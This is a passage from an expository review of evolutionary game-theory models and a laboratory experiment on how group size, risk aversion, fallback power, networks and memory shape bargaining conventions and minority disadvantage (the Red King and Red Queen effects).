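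That result depends on the same *fraction* of each group revising its behaviour. Bruner notes that the minority would again adapt faster if the same *number* of people in each group revised. In a population of 20 Greens and 80 Blues, if ten people from each group revised in each period, half of the Greens would revise but only an eighth of the Blues.

### Learning only from one's own encounters

O'Connor nevertheless found the effect among agents that choose best responses. She took the memory model of Axtell and colleagues, in which agents respond to the demands they remember, and made the groups unequal in size. Her main example has 20 agents, who remember ten encounters per group and can demand 4.5, 5 or 5.5. She ran the simulation 10,000 times and varied the larger group's share of the population from 50% to 90%. As that share rose, the larger group became more likely to get 5.5, and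 at some sizes it was nearly certain to.

This does not contradict Bruner's result, because agents in the two models get their information differently. In Bruner's best-response model, an agent revising its strategy responds to the behaviour of the whole other group, including members it has never met. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, give this as the reason neither group had an advantage in that model. O'Connor's agents know only what has happened to them. When 18 Blues and 2 Greens meet at random, a Green needs about 11 encounters on average to fill a memory with ten Blue demands, while a Blue needs about 95 to collect ten Green ones. The Greens have therefore adjusted to the Blues' early demands long before most Blues have much experience of Greens.

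Group size therefore affects speed in two ways. It determines how much each group has at stake in its dealings with the other, which matters under the replicator dynamics, and how much experience each group has of the other, which matters in the memory model. Either effect can occur without the other. The memory model also needs a weaker assumption about how people learn, because O'Connor's agents don't copy anyone. She points out that if the replicator dynamics represents imitation, people must copy only members of their own group, which is plausible for some behaviours but less so for others.

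The effect also appears in much smaller populations. Mohseni and colleagues simulated eight agents with memories who could demand only 4 or 6 and bargained only with the other group. With six agents on one side and two on the other, each minority member had three times as many encounters as each majority member. The majority ended up with 6 in 65% of runs. The replicator equations for the same game give 56% when one side adapts three times as fast as the other. Mohseni and colleagues chose these settings to match a laboratory experiment, and they warn readers not to take the exact figure very seriously.

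### Why the effect can approach certainty

The slow side's advantage is limited under the replicator dynamics, but O'Connor observes that it has no such limit in her memory model. Much of the difference probably comes from how the simulations begin. Bruner's runs start from many different mixtures of demands, including some in which most of the majority already demand 4 from the minority. O'Connor's agents start without memories and choose their first demands at random. Amadae and Watts checked her code and found that all three demands were equally likely, so her runs tend to start near an even mixture.

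That mixture strongly favours the lowest demand. When the other side's demands are evenly spread over 4.5, 5 and 5.5, demanding 4.5 always yields 4.5, while demanding 5 yields 3.3 on average and demanding 5.5 yields 1.8. An agent with ten memories will prefer 5 to 4.5 only if none of those ten partners demanded 5.5, so a minority that learns quickly is very likely to begin by asking for the least. The replicator dynamics would also produce the same winner every time if every run started from the same even mixture, because only the starting mixture is left to chance.

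Amadae and Watts tested this more directly by keeping the learning rule fixed and changing only the starting conditions. Their 200 agents play a Hawk-Dove game, in which two parties compete for a prize, and choose their moves based on their memories. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, two Doves share it, and two Hawks fight and share both the prize and the cost of the fight. When a fight cost more than twice the value of the prize and all agents chose their first moves by a fair coin toss, the majority dominated decisively. When they averaged over every combination of the two groups' initial tendencies, the majority still had the advantage, but the pattern was less stark. The near certainty in O'Connor's example should therefore be read as a result about groups that meet without any habits.

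O'Connor deliberately had agents make random first demands. Axtell and colleagues instead gave their agents random memories, and the agents' first demands were best responses to those memories. With a Low demand of 4 or more, that method would make most agents start by demanding Low, and the minority would quickly learn to exploit this. Random first demands keep that tendency out of the model, but real groups may well have it.

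The direction of the effect is less sensitive to the other settings. O'Connor tried populations of 10, 20 and 100 agents and memories of 2 to 20 encounters. With Low demands of 3, 4 and 4.5, the majority had the advantage in every case, although the size of the advantage varied. Results were very similar when agents made a random demand a tenth of the time. These random demands can move a population away from a convention, so O'Connor measured how much time it spent near each one.

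### When the smaller group has the advantage

Smaller groups adapt faster, but this is a disadvantage only if the best early response is a cautious one. In Bruner's version of the battle of the sexes, being small is an advantage. Members of one group prefer to meet at a coffeehouse and members of the other at a teahouse, but everyone would rather meet at either place than not meet. When the groups are equally large, each place is equally likely to become the convention for meetings between them, but the coffeehouse becomes the convention in over 64% of runs when coffee drinkers make up only 5% of the population.

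Unlike the demand game, this game has no safe option, because going to the other group's favourite place is no use if the partner goes elsewhere. Suppose that meeting at one's own favourite place is worth 2, meeting at the other is worth 1, and failing to meet is worth nothing. Going to one's favourite is the better choice when more than a third of the other group goes there. If every starting mixture in the majority is equally likely, the majority will be above that threshold two thirds of the time. A small minority will therefore usually settle on its own favourite, and the majority will slowly learn to go there too. In the 4/6 demand game, the corresponding threshold is two thirds.

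The demand game favours the minority when the split is unequal enough, in line with the rule about thresholds. In O'Connor's memory model, the smaller group was more likely to get the High demand when the Low demand was 1 or 2. This reversal was much weaker than the minority disadvantage it reversed, because very unequal demands also make the equal split more likely. With a Low demand of 2, the equal split was the most common outcome at every group size she plotted. Amadae and Watts found a similar reversal in the Hawk-Dove game. The minority dominated when agents chose their first moves by coin toss and the loss from a fight was less than twice the value of the prize.

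Whether a minority does worse in these models can also depend on how finely the parties can divide what they are bargaining over. When O'Connor let agents demand any whole number from 1 to 9, the minority had a small advantage. She explains that with more demands to choose from, agents do better on average by starting with higher ones, and the minority learns this first.

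## What strengthens, weakens or reverses minority disadvantage

A minority tends to get less when its best first response to the majority is a cautious demand. Anything that changes this first response can change which group gets the larger share, even if group sizes stay the same. In O'Connor's game with nine possible demands, for example, the minority has a small advantage that becomes a disadvantage when the agents dislike risk.

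### Risk aversion

So far, agents have cared only about the average amount they receive. A risk-averse person values each extra unit less than the one before, and may prefer a small but certain share to a gamble with a higher average. To represent this, O’Connor gives every agent the utility function

u(x) = 3 ln(x + 1)

where x is the amount received. Under this function, getting 8 is worth exactly twice as much as getting 2. The table shows how each demand does in the game with demands of 2, 5 and 8 when the other side's demands are evenly spread over the three.

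| Demand | Average amount | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Demanding 5 is best in both columns, but with risk aversion, demanding 2 moves ahead of demanding 8 and becomes a close second. The narrow gap matters because agents respond to small samples. A risk-averse agent prefers 2 to 5 if at least four of the ten partners it remembers demanded 8, whereas an agent that cares only about amounts does so if at least seven did. If partners choose at random, the chance that at least four demand 8 is 44%, and the chance that at least seven do is 2%.

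In O'Connor's simulations, risk aversion turned the Red Queen effect in this game into a Red King effect. As the majority grew, it became more likely to get 8, and equal splits became rarer. With nine demands, risk aversion lowers the best response to an even spread of demands from 5 to 3, and the majority again gained the advantage. The majority already had the advantage in the game with demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, and there it became certain to get the High demand as its share of the population rose.

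A taste for risk would have the opposite effect to risk aversion. O'Connor cites survey evidence that people with more assets are less risk averse, which suggests that the Red King effect is more likely to harm poor minorities than wealthy ones. The minority's attitude to risk probably matters more than the majority's, because the minority responds first.

### Opening demands and inherited norms

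In O'Connor's basic simulations, agents who have never met the other group make a random first demand. Real people are often wary of outsiders, and psychologists have found that they favour their own group even when a coin toss decided who belongs to it. O'Connor therefore had agents who were meeting the other group for the first time demand High with probability α and choose at random otherwise. After that, they responded to their memories as before.

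Both groups open this way, but these openings mainly harm the minority. With 18 Blues and 2 Greens, the Blues make 18 first demands between them, so each Green receives nine on average, nearly enough to fill a memory of ten. The Greens make only two first demands, so most Blues never receive one.

When the possible demands are 3, 5 and 7, a Green's best response is 3 if more than 40% of Blues demand 7. The share of Blues whose first demand is 7 passes 40% once α exceeds 10%. In simulations with a 90% majority, the majority's chance of getting 7 rose from 20% to about 85% as α increased. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, raising α turned the minority's advantage into a disadvantage. Equal splits generally became less likely as α increased.

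Groups can also bring a convention with them from elsewhere. O'Connor's examples include black academics entering traditionally white fields and women entering law. In this version of the model, with probability β, majority members open with High and minority members with Low. The results were similar, with a stronger Red King effect when the Low demand was 3 and a reversed Red Queen effect when it was 2. A minority that adapts quickly fits in with the demands it meets, whereas a slower one might hold out until the majority learned to treat it fairly. A group's small size can therefore help carry an old inequality into a new setting, whatever first caused it. By the same reasoning, an inherited norm that favours the minority should carry over, because High is the best response to a majority that opens with Low.

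### Links in a network

People often deal repeatedly with a few partners instead of meeting at random. Rubin and O'Connor (2018), in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, modelled 20 to 100 researchers on a network where each link was a collaboration and the partners bargained over work and credit. In each round, each researcher had a 10% chance of switching to the demand that would have earned them the most from their current collaborators.

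Every link between the groups joins one member of each, so members of the smaller group have more such links on average. In Rubin and O'Connor's example, 10 majority members and 5 minority members share 10 links, which gives each majority member one and each minority member two. If everyone starts with a random demand, each demand has the following chances of being the best response.

| | Low | Medium | High |
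|---|---|---|---|
| One link, either game | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two links, demands of 4, 5 and 6 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 |
| Two links, demands of 1, 5 and 9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 |

Someone with one partner demands whatever that partner leaves, but someone with two partners has to choose one demand for both. In the 4/5/6 game, one partner who demands 6 is enough to make 4 the best choice, while 6 is best only if both partners demand 4. The minority therefore starts by conceding, and the majority learns to exploit this.

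Both groups revise their demands equally often, so this disadvantage does not come from one group adapting faster. When the possible demands are 1, 5 and 9, people with two partners most often do best by demanding 5, which leads their partners to demand 5 as well. Accordingly, Rubin and O'Connor found no equivalent in their simulations of the Red Queen effect, which favours the minority. How strongly people tended to link within their own group did not affect which side got more.

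Choosing partners can protect a minority from an unequal convention, but it can also separate the groups. Rubin and O'Connor modelled researchers who already followed a 6/4 convention favouring the majority between groups and an equal split within them. Each researcher could keep only a limited number of links and could replace one with a better one. Minority members earned 4 from majority partners and 5 from each other, so they left their majority partners when they could. As long as the minority was large enough to fill its members' links, at least 95% of all links ended up within the groups.

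A minority that stops working with the majority avoids the smaller share but also loses any added benefit of those collaborations. If collaborations between the groups produce 14 instead of 10, a minority member's 40% share is 5.6, and staying is worthwhile despite the unequal split. If they produce 12, the share is 4.8, and leaving is better.

When demands and links evolved together, the groups became partly segregated. Unequal links tended to disappear and fair ones to survive. Majority members who had lost all their minority partners kept their High demands, because they had no further encounters to learn from.

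### Errors in reading labels

An unequal convention works only if people can tell which group a partner belongs to. In Bruner's model, people identify a partner's group correctly with probability r and otherwise mistake it for the other group. With a minority of 25%, r had to be above 0.95 for the convention that gives the minority 4 to be more likely than it is between equal-sized groups whose members are always identified correctly. Below that, the equal split became overwhelmingly likely.

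This is because errors make the majority's demands of 6 fail more often. Suppose Blues take 6 from Greens, members of the same group split equally, and r is 0.95. A Blue then correctly recognises a Green in 23.75% of encounters and mistakes another Blue for a Green in 3.75%. About 14% of the people who look Green to a Blue are actually Blue, and a demand of 6 fails against them. It also fails against the 5% of Greens who mistake the Blue for a fellow Green and demand 5.

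Blues who demand 6 from apparent Greens get 4.92 on average, while those who demand 5 get 4.97. Blues therefore do better by demanding half, and the convention breaks down. If people misread only 3% of labels, demanding 6 yields 5.33 and demanding 5 yields 4.99, so the convention holds.

Bruner notes that the cutoff depends on the size of the minority but thinks the Red King effect generally persists despite a relatively high level of error. That seems right for large minorities but not for very small ones, because the smaller the minority, the larger the share of its apparent members who are misidentified members of the majority. The same calculation puts the cutoff at about 91% for groups of equal size and 99.8% for a minority of 1%. Very small minorities are the most likely to end up with 4 when labels are perfect, but even rare errors can prevent this.

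### What each side gets when bargaining fails

In the games so far, a failed deal has left both sides with nothing. In practice, one side often has more to fall back on. A failed project may hardly affect an established professor, for example, but could end a graduate student's career. *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (Bruner and O'Connor, 2016) models such differences in power and finds that they can put the less powerful partner at a disadvantage.

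The table shows the average payoff from each demand in the 4/5/6 game when the other side makes each demand equally often. The fallback is what a party gets if the deal fails.

| Fallback | Demand 4 | Demand 5 | Demand 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |

A better fallback makes high demands less risky. Minority members who get 3 if bargaining fails do best to demand 5 at first, so adapting quickly no longer leads them to concede. If the majority has the better fallback, it has less reason to lower its demands, which adds to the advantage of its size.

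In *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, O'Connor describes two other forms of power that she and Bruner studied. One is income from other sources, which makes each bargain matter less. In the discrete-time replicator equation, a demand spreads according to the ratio of its payoff to the group's average payoff. If these are 4 and 3.5, the ratio is 1.14, but adding an outside income of 10 to both reduces it to 1.04. The richer group therefore adapts more slowly, which is an advantage in the 4/5/6 game but should be a drawback when the split is very unequal.

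The other form of power is being able to avoid bargaining, for example by publishing alone. Someone who can earn 4.5 alone has no reason to accept 4 from a partner. Bruner and O'Connor found that groups with more of either form of power did better under the conventions that emerged.

A whole group can benefit even if only a few of its members are powerful. *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2020) gives some agents in a memory model a better fallback, which is the payoff they receive when bargaining fails. In one example, an agent remembers one partner demanding 5 and three demanding 6. With a fallback of 0, demands of 4, 5 and 6 against these partners would have earned totals of 16, 5 and 0, so the agent demands 4. With a fallback of 4, the totals are 16, 17 and 16, so the agent demands 5.

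In a population of ten agents split into two equal groups, one powerful member made its whole group more likely to get 6. Members of the other group learned to be cautious with the powerful agent and then treated the rest of its group the same way. This happened even when agents kept a separate memory of each partner, as long as they relied on their experience of the group when they met someone new. If agents had permanent partners from the start, only the powerful ones benefited.

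A few powerful members could protect a minority. LaCroix and O'Connor found that a single powerful member has less effect in a larger population, where it is a smaller share of its group. This suggests that one powerful member would help a small group more than a large one.

### Coercive bargaining

Failing to agree can also be worse than getting nothing. Amadae and Watts use the Hawk-Dove game to study coercive bargaining, where resisting an aggressive partner hurts the player who resists. If the prize is worth 10 and a fight does 25 in damage, two Hawks lose 7.5 each.

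Playing Hawk is the better choice only if the share of Hawks on the other side is below the value of the prize divided by the cost of a fight. That cutoff is 40% when a fight costs 25 and 80% when it costs 12.5. If first moves are decided by coin toss, half of them are Hawk, so a minority that adapts quickly learns to play Dove when a fight costs 25 and Hawk when it costs 12.5. This explains why, after such openings, the majority benefits when fights are more costly and the minority benefits when they are less costly.

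A different opening rule can reverse this pattern. In another experiment, Amadae and Watts had agents open with their best response to a partner who plays Hawk half the time. At a conflict cost of 25, everyone opened with Dove, so the minority quickly learned to play Hawk and came to dominate. At 12.5, everyone opened with Hawk, and the majority dominated. The reversal did not hold at the most extreme costs they tested. In the middle range, costly conflict favours the majority only if the threat of it does not make people more likely to open with Dove.

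Amadae and Watts also varied how aggressively each group opened. Either group could improve its prospects by opening more aggressively, but when both became more aggressive by the same amount, the majority tended to gain more.

### Combining the conditions

Some of these conditions are likely to occur together. Members of a poor minority may be averse to risk, have little to fall back on and meet majority members who expect them to concede. All three make Low a more likely first response. O'Connor's 2022 survey describes models in which people who belong to both a minority and a less powerful group can expect significantly lower payoffs.

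A moderately good fallback can outweigh both a minority's risk aversion and high demands from some of the majority. In the 4/5/6 game, a minority facing random first demands does best to open with 5 if its fallback is above 2. This threshold rises to about 2.5 if the minority's members have O'Connor's risk-averse utility. If a quarter of the majority always open with 6 and the rest choose at random, the threshold is 3, or about 3.2 if the minority is also risk averse.

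A good fallback for the majority can also cancel the protection that label errors give the minority. With a minority of 25% and 5% label errors, the majority Blues did slightly better by demanding 5 from apparent Greens than by demanding 6. If Blues can fall back on 2 when a deal fails, demanding 6 yields 5.28 and demanding 5 yields 4.98. The unequal convention is then stable again, because failed deals reduce the majority's payoff by less.

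## Memory, information and the long run

A convention that favours one group may not last. People sometimes make unusual demands because they misjudge a deal, test what they can get or don't know the custom. If enough of them do this at about the same time, others adjust, and the whole population can move to a different convention. Over a long period, which convention the groups reach first matters less than which one is hardest to leave.

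### Young's model

*An evolutionary model of bargaining* (Young, 1993) studies bargaining with the memory model that Axtell and colleagues and O'Connor later adapted. Two separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, play the Nash demand game against each other, and in each round one buyer and one seller are picked at random. As in the later versions, players choose best responses but make errors with a small probability, ε. Players in the later versions rely only on their own encounters, but here each player first sees what the other side demanded in a sample of past deals, including deals between other people. The two new demands then join the history that later players sample.

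If neither side makes errors and both sample only part of the history, play eventually settles on a convention and stays there. With complete information, the two sides could get stuck in a cycle.

With errors, no convention is permanent, but some last far longer than others. A convention is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the error rate ε shrinks towards zero. Usually only one convention meets this condition, and the population spends nearly all its time there when errors are very rare.

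That convention can be found by counting the fewest errors that could move the population from each convention to another. Each additional error required makes such a move rarer by a factor of roughly 1/ε. Young showed that in this game the stochastically stable division is the one for which this minimum number of errors is largest.

### An example with unequal samples

Suppose each buying agent in the machinery market sees a sample of 60 past deals and each seller sees a sample of 40. They divide 10 in whole units, and everyone cares only about the average amount they get. The convention gives buyers 6 and sellers 4.

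Some sellers now demand 5 by mistake. If a buyer's sample contains i of these demands, the buyer expects 6 × (1 − i/60) from insisting on 6 and 5 from giving way, which are equal when i is 10. If buyers instead demand 7 by mistake, a seller whose sample contains i of these demands expects 4 × (1 − i/40) from insisting on 4 and 3 from giving way, which are also equal when i is 10. The same calculation for other divisions gives the following numbers, rounded up.

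| Buyers' share | Errors that make a buyer give way | Errors that make a seller give way | Easiest escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 20 | 8 |

Players can also err by asking for too little, which may tempt the other side to ask for more, but upsetting any of these divisions that way takes more errors than the easiest way of upsetting it. The division that gives buyers 6 is therefore the stable one. At an equal split, a seller gives way after eight excessive demands, but a buyer only after twelve.

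In general, let buyers have samples of size a and utility function u, and sellers samples of size b and utility function v, and let x be the buyers' share of a resource of size 1. If the smallest possible change in a demand is δ, a buyer gives way after about a × δ × u′(x)/u(x) errors, and a seller after about b × δ × v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x). The stable division makes these two numbers equal. As δ becomes small, it approaches the value of x that maximises

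u(x)ᵃ × v(1 − x)ᵇ

This is a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the plain product of the two parties' utilities. When both sides care only about amounts, buyers get a/(a + b), or 60% in the example, and equal samples give an equal split. Risk aversion lowers a side's share, as it often did in O'Connor's simulations. If samples are equal but the sellers' utility is the square root of their share, they get a third.

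### Why a longer record usually helps

Ten unusual demands make up a quarter of a 40-deal sample but only a sixth of a 60-deal sample. The side that draws on more past deals therefore reacts less to a run of unusual demands, so the other side's mistakes seldom push it into a concession. O'Connor treats Young's result as another case of the Red King effect, in which a long institutional memory has the same effect as a large group size in her own model.

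Like the Red King effect, however, this advantage can reverse if the only possible splits are very unequal. If the samples are still 60 and 40 but only two demands are allowed, it takes 20 errors in the 4/6 game to leave the convention that gives buyers 6, and 14 to leave the one that gives sellers 6, so the better informed buyers have the advantage. In the 1/9 game, it takes 5 errors to leave the convention that gives buyers 9 and 7 to leave the one that gives sellers 9, so the sellers have the advantage.

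The reason is that a different side moves first. In the 4/6 game, the easiest way out of the convention begins when the side that gets 6 meets too many high demands and settles for 4. A long record makes this less likely. A side that gets 9 would have to meet high demands almost every time before it settled for 1. But a side that gets 1 has little to lose, and will try for 9 after seeing only a few partners demand 1 by mistake. A long record then works against the disadvantaged side, because it has to see more of these mistakes before it tries for more. When demands can change in small steps, both sides can leave a convention by conceding a little, and the longer record helps.

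### Who tells whom about past deals

Gallo's *Bargaining and social structure* (2011) keeps Young's bargaining procedure but has players learn about past deals from contacts in their own group. Each contact passes on a certain number of reports on average, so people with more or closer contacts have larger samples. Gallo proved that each group's weight in the Nash solution is the sample size of its least informed member. Everyone in a group, including the members with the best contacts, ends up with the same share.

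If one buying agent in the example saw 20 deals instead of 60, the weights would be 20 and 40, and the buyers' share would fall to about a third. A few excessive demands from sellers are enough to make this agent concede. If chance picks it several times in a row, sellers see its low demands in their samples and start asking for more, soon from other buyers too. The model can ignore how unlikely such a run of picks is because, when errors are rare enough, one more error is even less likely. In a large market with fairly frequent errors, a single badly informed member should matter much less.

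A group does best if its contacts are strong and evenly spread, since extra links between well-connected members don't help the least informed. Group size has no direct effect on the result, so a minority whose members keep each other well informed can get more than a majority whose members don't. If buyers and sellers all learn from the same network and have the same number of links and the same attitude to risk, the only stable division is an equal split.

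Gallo (2020), in *Communication Networks in Markets*, tested these predictions in the laboratory. Choi, Gallo and Kariv (2015), in *Networks in the laboratory*, describe the design. Six participants acted as buyers, each keeping the same position in a network for 50 rounds, while a computer played the seller. Before each round, each participant saw a random sample of what the seller had demanded from the people linked to them.

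| Network of six buyers | Links | Fewest links of any buyer | Buyers' demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has four links | 12 | 4 | Highest |
| Circle | 6 | 2 | In between |
| Circle of four, with two others attached by one link each | 6 | 1 | Lowest |
| Star | 5 | 1 | Lowest |

The second and third networks have the same number of links, so the difference between them supports the prediction about evenness in particular. Demands also converged to a level that did not depend on a participant's position. The experiment is a weaker test of the long-run theory, because fifty rounds are few for a theory about how populations drift between conventions, and a computer played the seller, so only one side consisted of people.

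Gallo's evidence from a real market is more indirect. At New York's Fulton fish market, Asian buyers paid white sellers significantly less than white buyers did for the same fish. Gallo suggests this was because Asian buyers shared more information about prices. Consistent with this, the gap appeared only after a few hours of trading, and prices became more uniform over time among Asian buyers but not among white ones. But he had no direct record of who talked to whom, so he relied on field observations and sociological studies to infer that Asian buyers had a denser network.

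### Advantages that fade or reverse

Veller and colleagues show that, over long periods, why a population adapts quickly matters more than how quickly it adapts. They studied Bergstrom and Lachmann's game in finite populations, where a strategy can succeed by chance even if it has a lower payoff. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random member of the same population. The process can also describe people who copy each other, with mutations as random experiments.

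An individual's chance of reproducing depends on its fitness, which is 1 + w × its payoff. The strength of selection, w, determines how much the payoff affects fitness. Veller and colleagues varied w, generation time, mutation rate and population size one at a time. They compared the populations after 50 generations with the same populations after 50,000, when the starting point no longer mattered.

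The results again depend on k, the payoff each side gets when both are generous, compared with 2 and 1 at a convention.

| Source of faster evolution | k below 1/(1 + w) | k above 1/(1 + w) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Red Queen at first, no effect in the long run | Red King at first, no effect in the long run |
| More frequent mutations | No effect | No effect |
| Stronger selection | Red Queen at first, Red King in the long run | Red King at first, Red Queen in the long run |
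| Larger population | Red Queen at first, Red King in the long run | Red King at first, Red Queen in the long run |

The short-run entries come from computations with particular parameter values. The long-run entries are exact for very rare mutations, provided the populations are large enough and differ only slightly in selection strength or size.

Shorter generations and more frequent mutations have no lasting effect because they speed up moves into and out of a population's preferred convention equally. Selection strength and population size affect the two directions unequally. To switch conventions, one population first has to drift to a strategy with a lower payoff, and selection then pulls the other population along. Because the first step is rare, it largely determines how long each convention lasts.

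If k is large, the favoured population is usually the first to move away from the convention. It becomes generous while its partners are still generous, and gets k instead of 2. Strong selection prevents this, which helps the population keep its advantage. If k is small, the disadvantaged population usually moves first, becoming selfish and getting 0 instead of 1. A population under weak selection does this more easily, so it sooner escapes the convention that disadvantages it. When k is small, weak selection therefore contributes most to a lasting Red King effect.

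Small differences in selection strength can shift the long-run outcome. In one example with 100 individuals on each side, Veller and colleagues raised one population's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16. The time it spent at its preferred convention, relative to the other convention, rose by 35% when k was 1.5 and fell by 30% when k was 0.8. Changing relative mutation rates or generation times across ten orders of magnitude had a smaller effect. The pattern is less reliable when mutations are very common. In that case, for large k, the long-run Red Queen effect of stronger selection became a weak Red King effect.

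### What this means for bargaining and for minorities

The same reasoning applies to the demand game with two demands. In the 4/6 game, the favoured side loses 2 by drifting to Low, while the disadvantaged side loses 4 by drifting to High, so the favoured side is more likely to move first, as when k is large. In the 1/9 game, these losses are 8 and 1, so the disadvantaged side is more likely to move first. When selection is weak, the dividing line is again a Low demand of half the High demand. Stronger selection helps a group keep 6 in the 4/6 game but makes it harder to escape from 1 in the 1/9 game.

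This agrees with the error counts in Young's model, although the effects have opposite names. A long record and strong selection both make a group less likely to change its behavior by chance, and in the 4/6 game the group that is less likely to change does better over the long run. The result is called a Red King effect in Young's model because a long record slows a group's response, and a Red Queen effect in the other model because strong selection speeds it up.

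Veller and colleagues also looked briefly at a bargaining game in which demands can take any value. When payoffs depended mainly on a player's own demand, as they do in ordinary bargaining, faster evolution was an advantage in both the short and the long run. The long-run advantage again came mostly from stronger selection and larger populations.

In a population of 20 Greens and 80 Blues, selection on how to treat the other group is four times as strong among Greens, but there are only a quarter as many of them. A group's resistance to drift depends roughly on its size multiplied by the strength of selection, so to a first approximation the two groups are equally resistant. The cultural Red King effect makes the minority more likely to start out with 4, but by this calculation the majority has no lasting advantage from size alone.

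### Conventions formed once and conventions under repeated shocks

Whether a population ever reaches the long run depends on how often it changes conventions. In the mutualism game with 50 individuals on each side, Veller and colleagues put the wait for a change at about 1,000 to 10,000 generations. Under strong selection, the wait grows exponentially with population size. By their approximate formula, with w = 0.05, going from 50 to 500 individuals makes it about 600 million times as long.

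The error rate matters as much as size. In the machinery market, ten excessive demands in a sample of 60 would make a buyer give up 6. If sellers make such demands in 1% of deals, about one sample in two billion contains at least ten, compared with about 7% of samples if they make them in 10% of deals. A single concession doesn't overturn the convention, but at the higher rate concessions are common enough to build on one another.

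The short-run prediction therefore applies when a convention forms once in a large population with few errors. The outcome then depends on the opening demands, which side adapts faster and how unequal the possible splits are. Even after its cause is gone, a disadvantage that began this way can take far longer to disappear than the market lasts. The long-run prediction applies in small groups with frequent independent errors, where each side's share depends on how well it withstands those errors.

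Unlike many small shocks, a large common shock, such as a new law or a wave of newcomers, can make past deals useless as a guide, so that both sides have to learn again from new opening demands. The short-run prediction then applies again, and a minority that adapts faster runs the same risk of conceding after each such shock.

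## Tests with human groups and the dispute over what the models explain

All the results so far on how group size affects bargaining come from equations and simulations. Mohseni and colleagues tested the idea on people, using about the simplest game in which the models predict that a minority will do worse.

### Six people against two

The experiment had 14 sessions of eight people, 112 in all. In each session, the researchers randomly assigned six participants to a majority and two to a minority, and kept these groups for 100 rounds. In every round, each minority member bargained with a randomly chosen majority member while the other four majority members waited. Minority members therefore played all 100 rounds, and majority members about 33 on average.

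Participants chose between the two options of the 4/6 demand game, and after each encounter they saw what the other player had chosen and earned. They received $7 for taking part, plus their average payoff in dollars from five randomly chosen rounds. The researchers did not tell them that they were divided into groups. The instructions avoided the word "demand" in case it made people worry about being too demanding.

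The researchers predicted that minority members would end up demanding Low more often than majority members, and that this gap would grow as people learned. Both predictions held on average. The gap was 2 percentage points in the first 20 rounds and 19 points in the last 20, when minority members demanded Low 69% of the time and majority members 50%.

In this game, the two players earn different amounts only when one demands 4 and the other 6, which makes a difference of 2. A gap of 19 points therefore means that minority members earned about 0.38 less per encounter than their partners, whereas they would have earned 2 less under a settled 6/4 convention.

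The sessions varied widely. The table shows how often each side demanded Low in the last 20 rounds, starting with the sessions in which the minority conceded most relative to the majority.

| Session | Setting | Minority demanding Low | Majority demanding Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Laboratory | 100% | 8% |
| 9 | Online | 100% | 26% |
| 2 | Online | 90% | 44% |
| 7 | Online | 85% | 42% |
| 1 | Online | 68% | 33% |
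| 8 | Online | 80% | 47% |
| 11 | Laboratory | 73% | 46% |
| 4 | Online | 65% | 58% |
| 5 | Online | 48% | 44% |
| 6 | Online | 50% | 53% |
| 13 | Laboratory | 50% | 53% |
| 10 | Online | 78% | 82% |
| 3 | Online | 53% | 65% |
| 14 | Laboratory | 30% | 71% |

The minority demanded Low more often in nine sessions, and the majority did in five. Only session 12 came close to a convention. In most of the others, at least one side was still mixing its demands after 100 rounds, so the experiment mainly shows which way groups were drifting. Mohseni and colleagues had expected something like this, because behaviour in earlier laboratory tests of evolutionary models had also followed the predicted trends only roughly.

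### How strong the evidence is

The 19-point gap has a one-sided p-value of 0.04. If group size made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large against the minority about 4% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts gaps in the minority's favor, would give about 0.08 using the reported averages. It would give just under 0.05 using the session figures in the table, which imply a slightly larger gap. The one-sided p-value for the growth of the gap during the session is 0.027.

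The researchers also report a Bayes factor of 3.39 for the gap, meaning the results are about 3.4 times as probable if minorities concede more as they are if group size has no effect. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of a real effect at about 77%. But the experiment had a power of only 0.58, so if the true effect were as large as the one observed, an experiment of this size would detect it only 58% of the time. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right.

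Most of the evidence comes from the size of the gaps. A fair coin tossed 14 times lands heads nine or more times in about one case in five, so the count of sessions is weak evidence by itself. However, the gap was larger than 25 points in eight sessions, and the minority conceded more in seven of those. If majorities really came out ahead in 65% of sessions, as they did in the researchers' simulation, an experiment that relied on counting alone would need nearly 70 sessions to have an 80% chance of telling this apart from a coin toss.

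The first ten sessions ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A software change there forced the researchers to move the last four to a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. They found no significant difference between the two settings, but with so few laboratory sessions they could have missed a large one. The standard error of that comparison was 0.23, larger than the whole effect of group size.

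### What the design isolates

Participants knew nothing about groups, so the gap cannot come from prejudice or loyalty to their own group. Random assignment also rules out systematic differences in character between the groups. The main remaining difference is how often people played, which is what makes minorities learn faster in the models.

Playing less often can affect people in other ways, though. Majority members sat out two rounds in three, and some may have grown bored or treated each turn as a rare chance to earn money. In *Using math to understand inequity* (Oxford University Press, 2020), O'Connor writes that the smaller groups earned less "perhaps because of the very mechanism we had identified". Repeating the experiment with demands of 1 and 9 could test this. The minority should then earn more than the majority if the speed of learning is the cause, but there is no obvious reason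 why the new demands would reverse an effect of boredom.

The experiment also left out group labels. Every partner came from the other group, so participants could follow a convention between the groups while treating everyone they met alike. This made the game easier to learn, but the experiment did not test whether people learn to make different demands of different groups.

The researchers deliberately left out the equal split because people in laboratories strongly favour fair divisions, even where their behaviour outside is far from fair. They acknowledge that the results may apply less directly where a fair split is possible. If participants could have demanded 5, many probably would have, and the gap would probably have been smaller.

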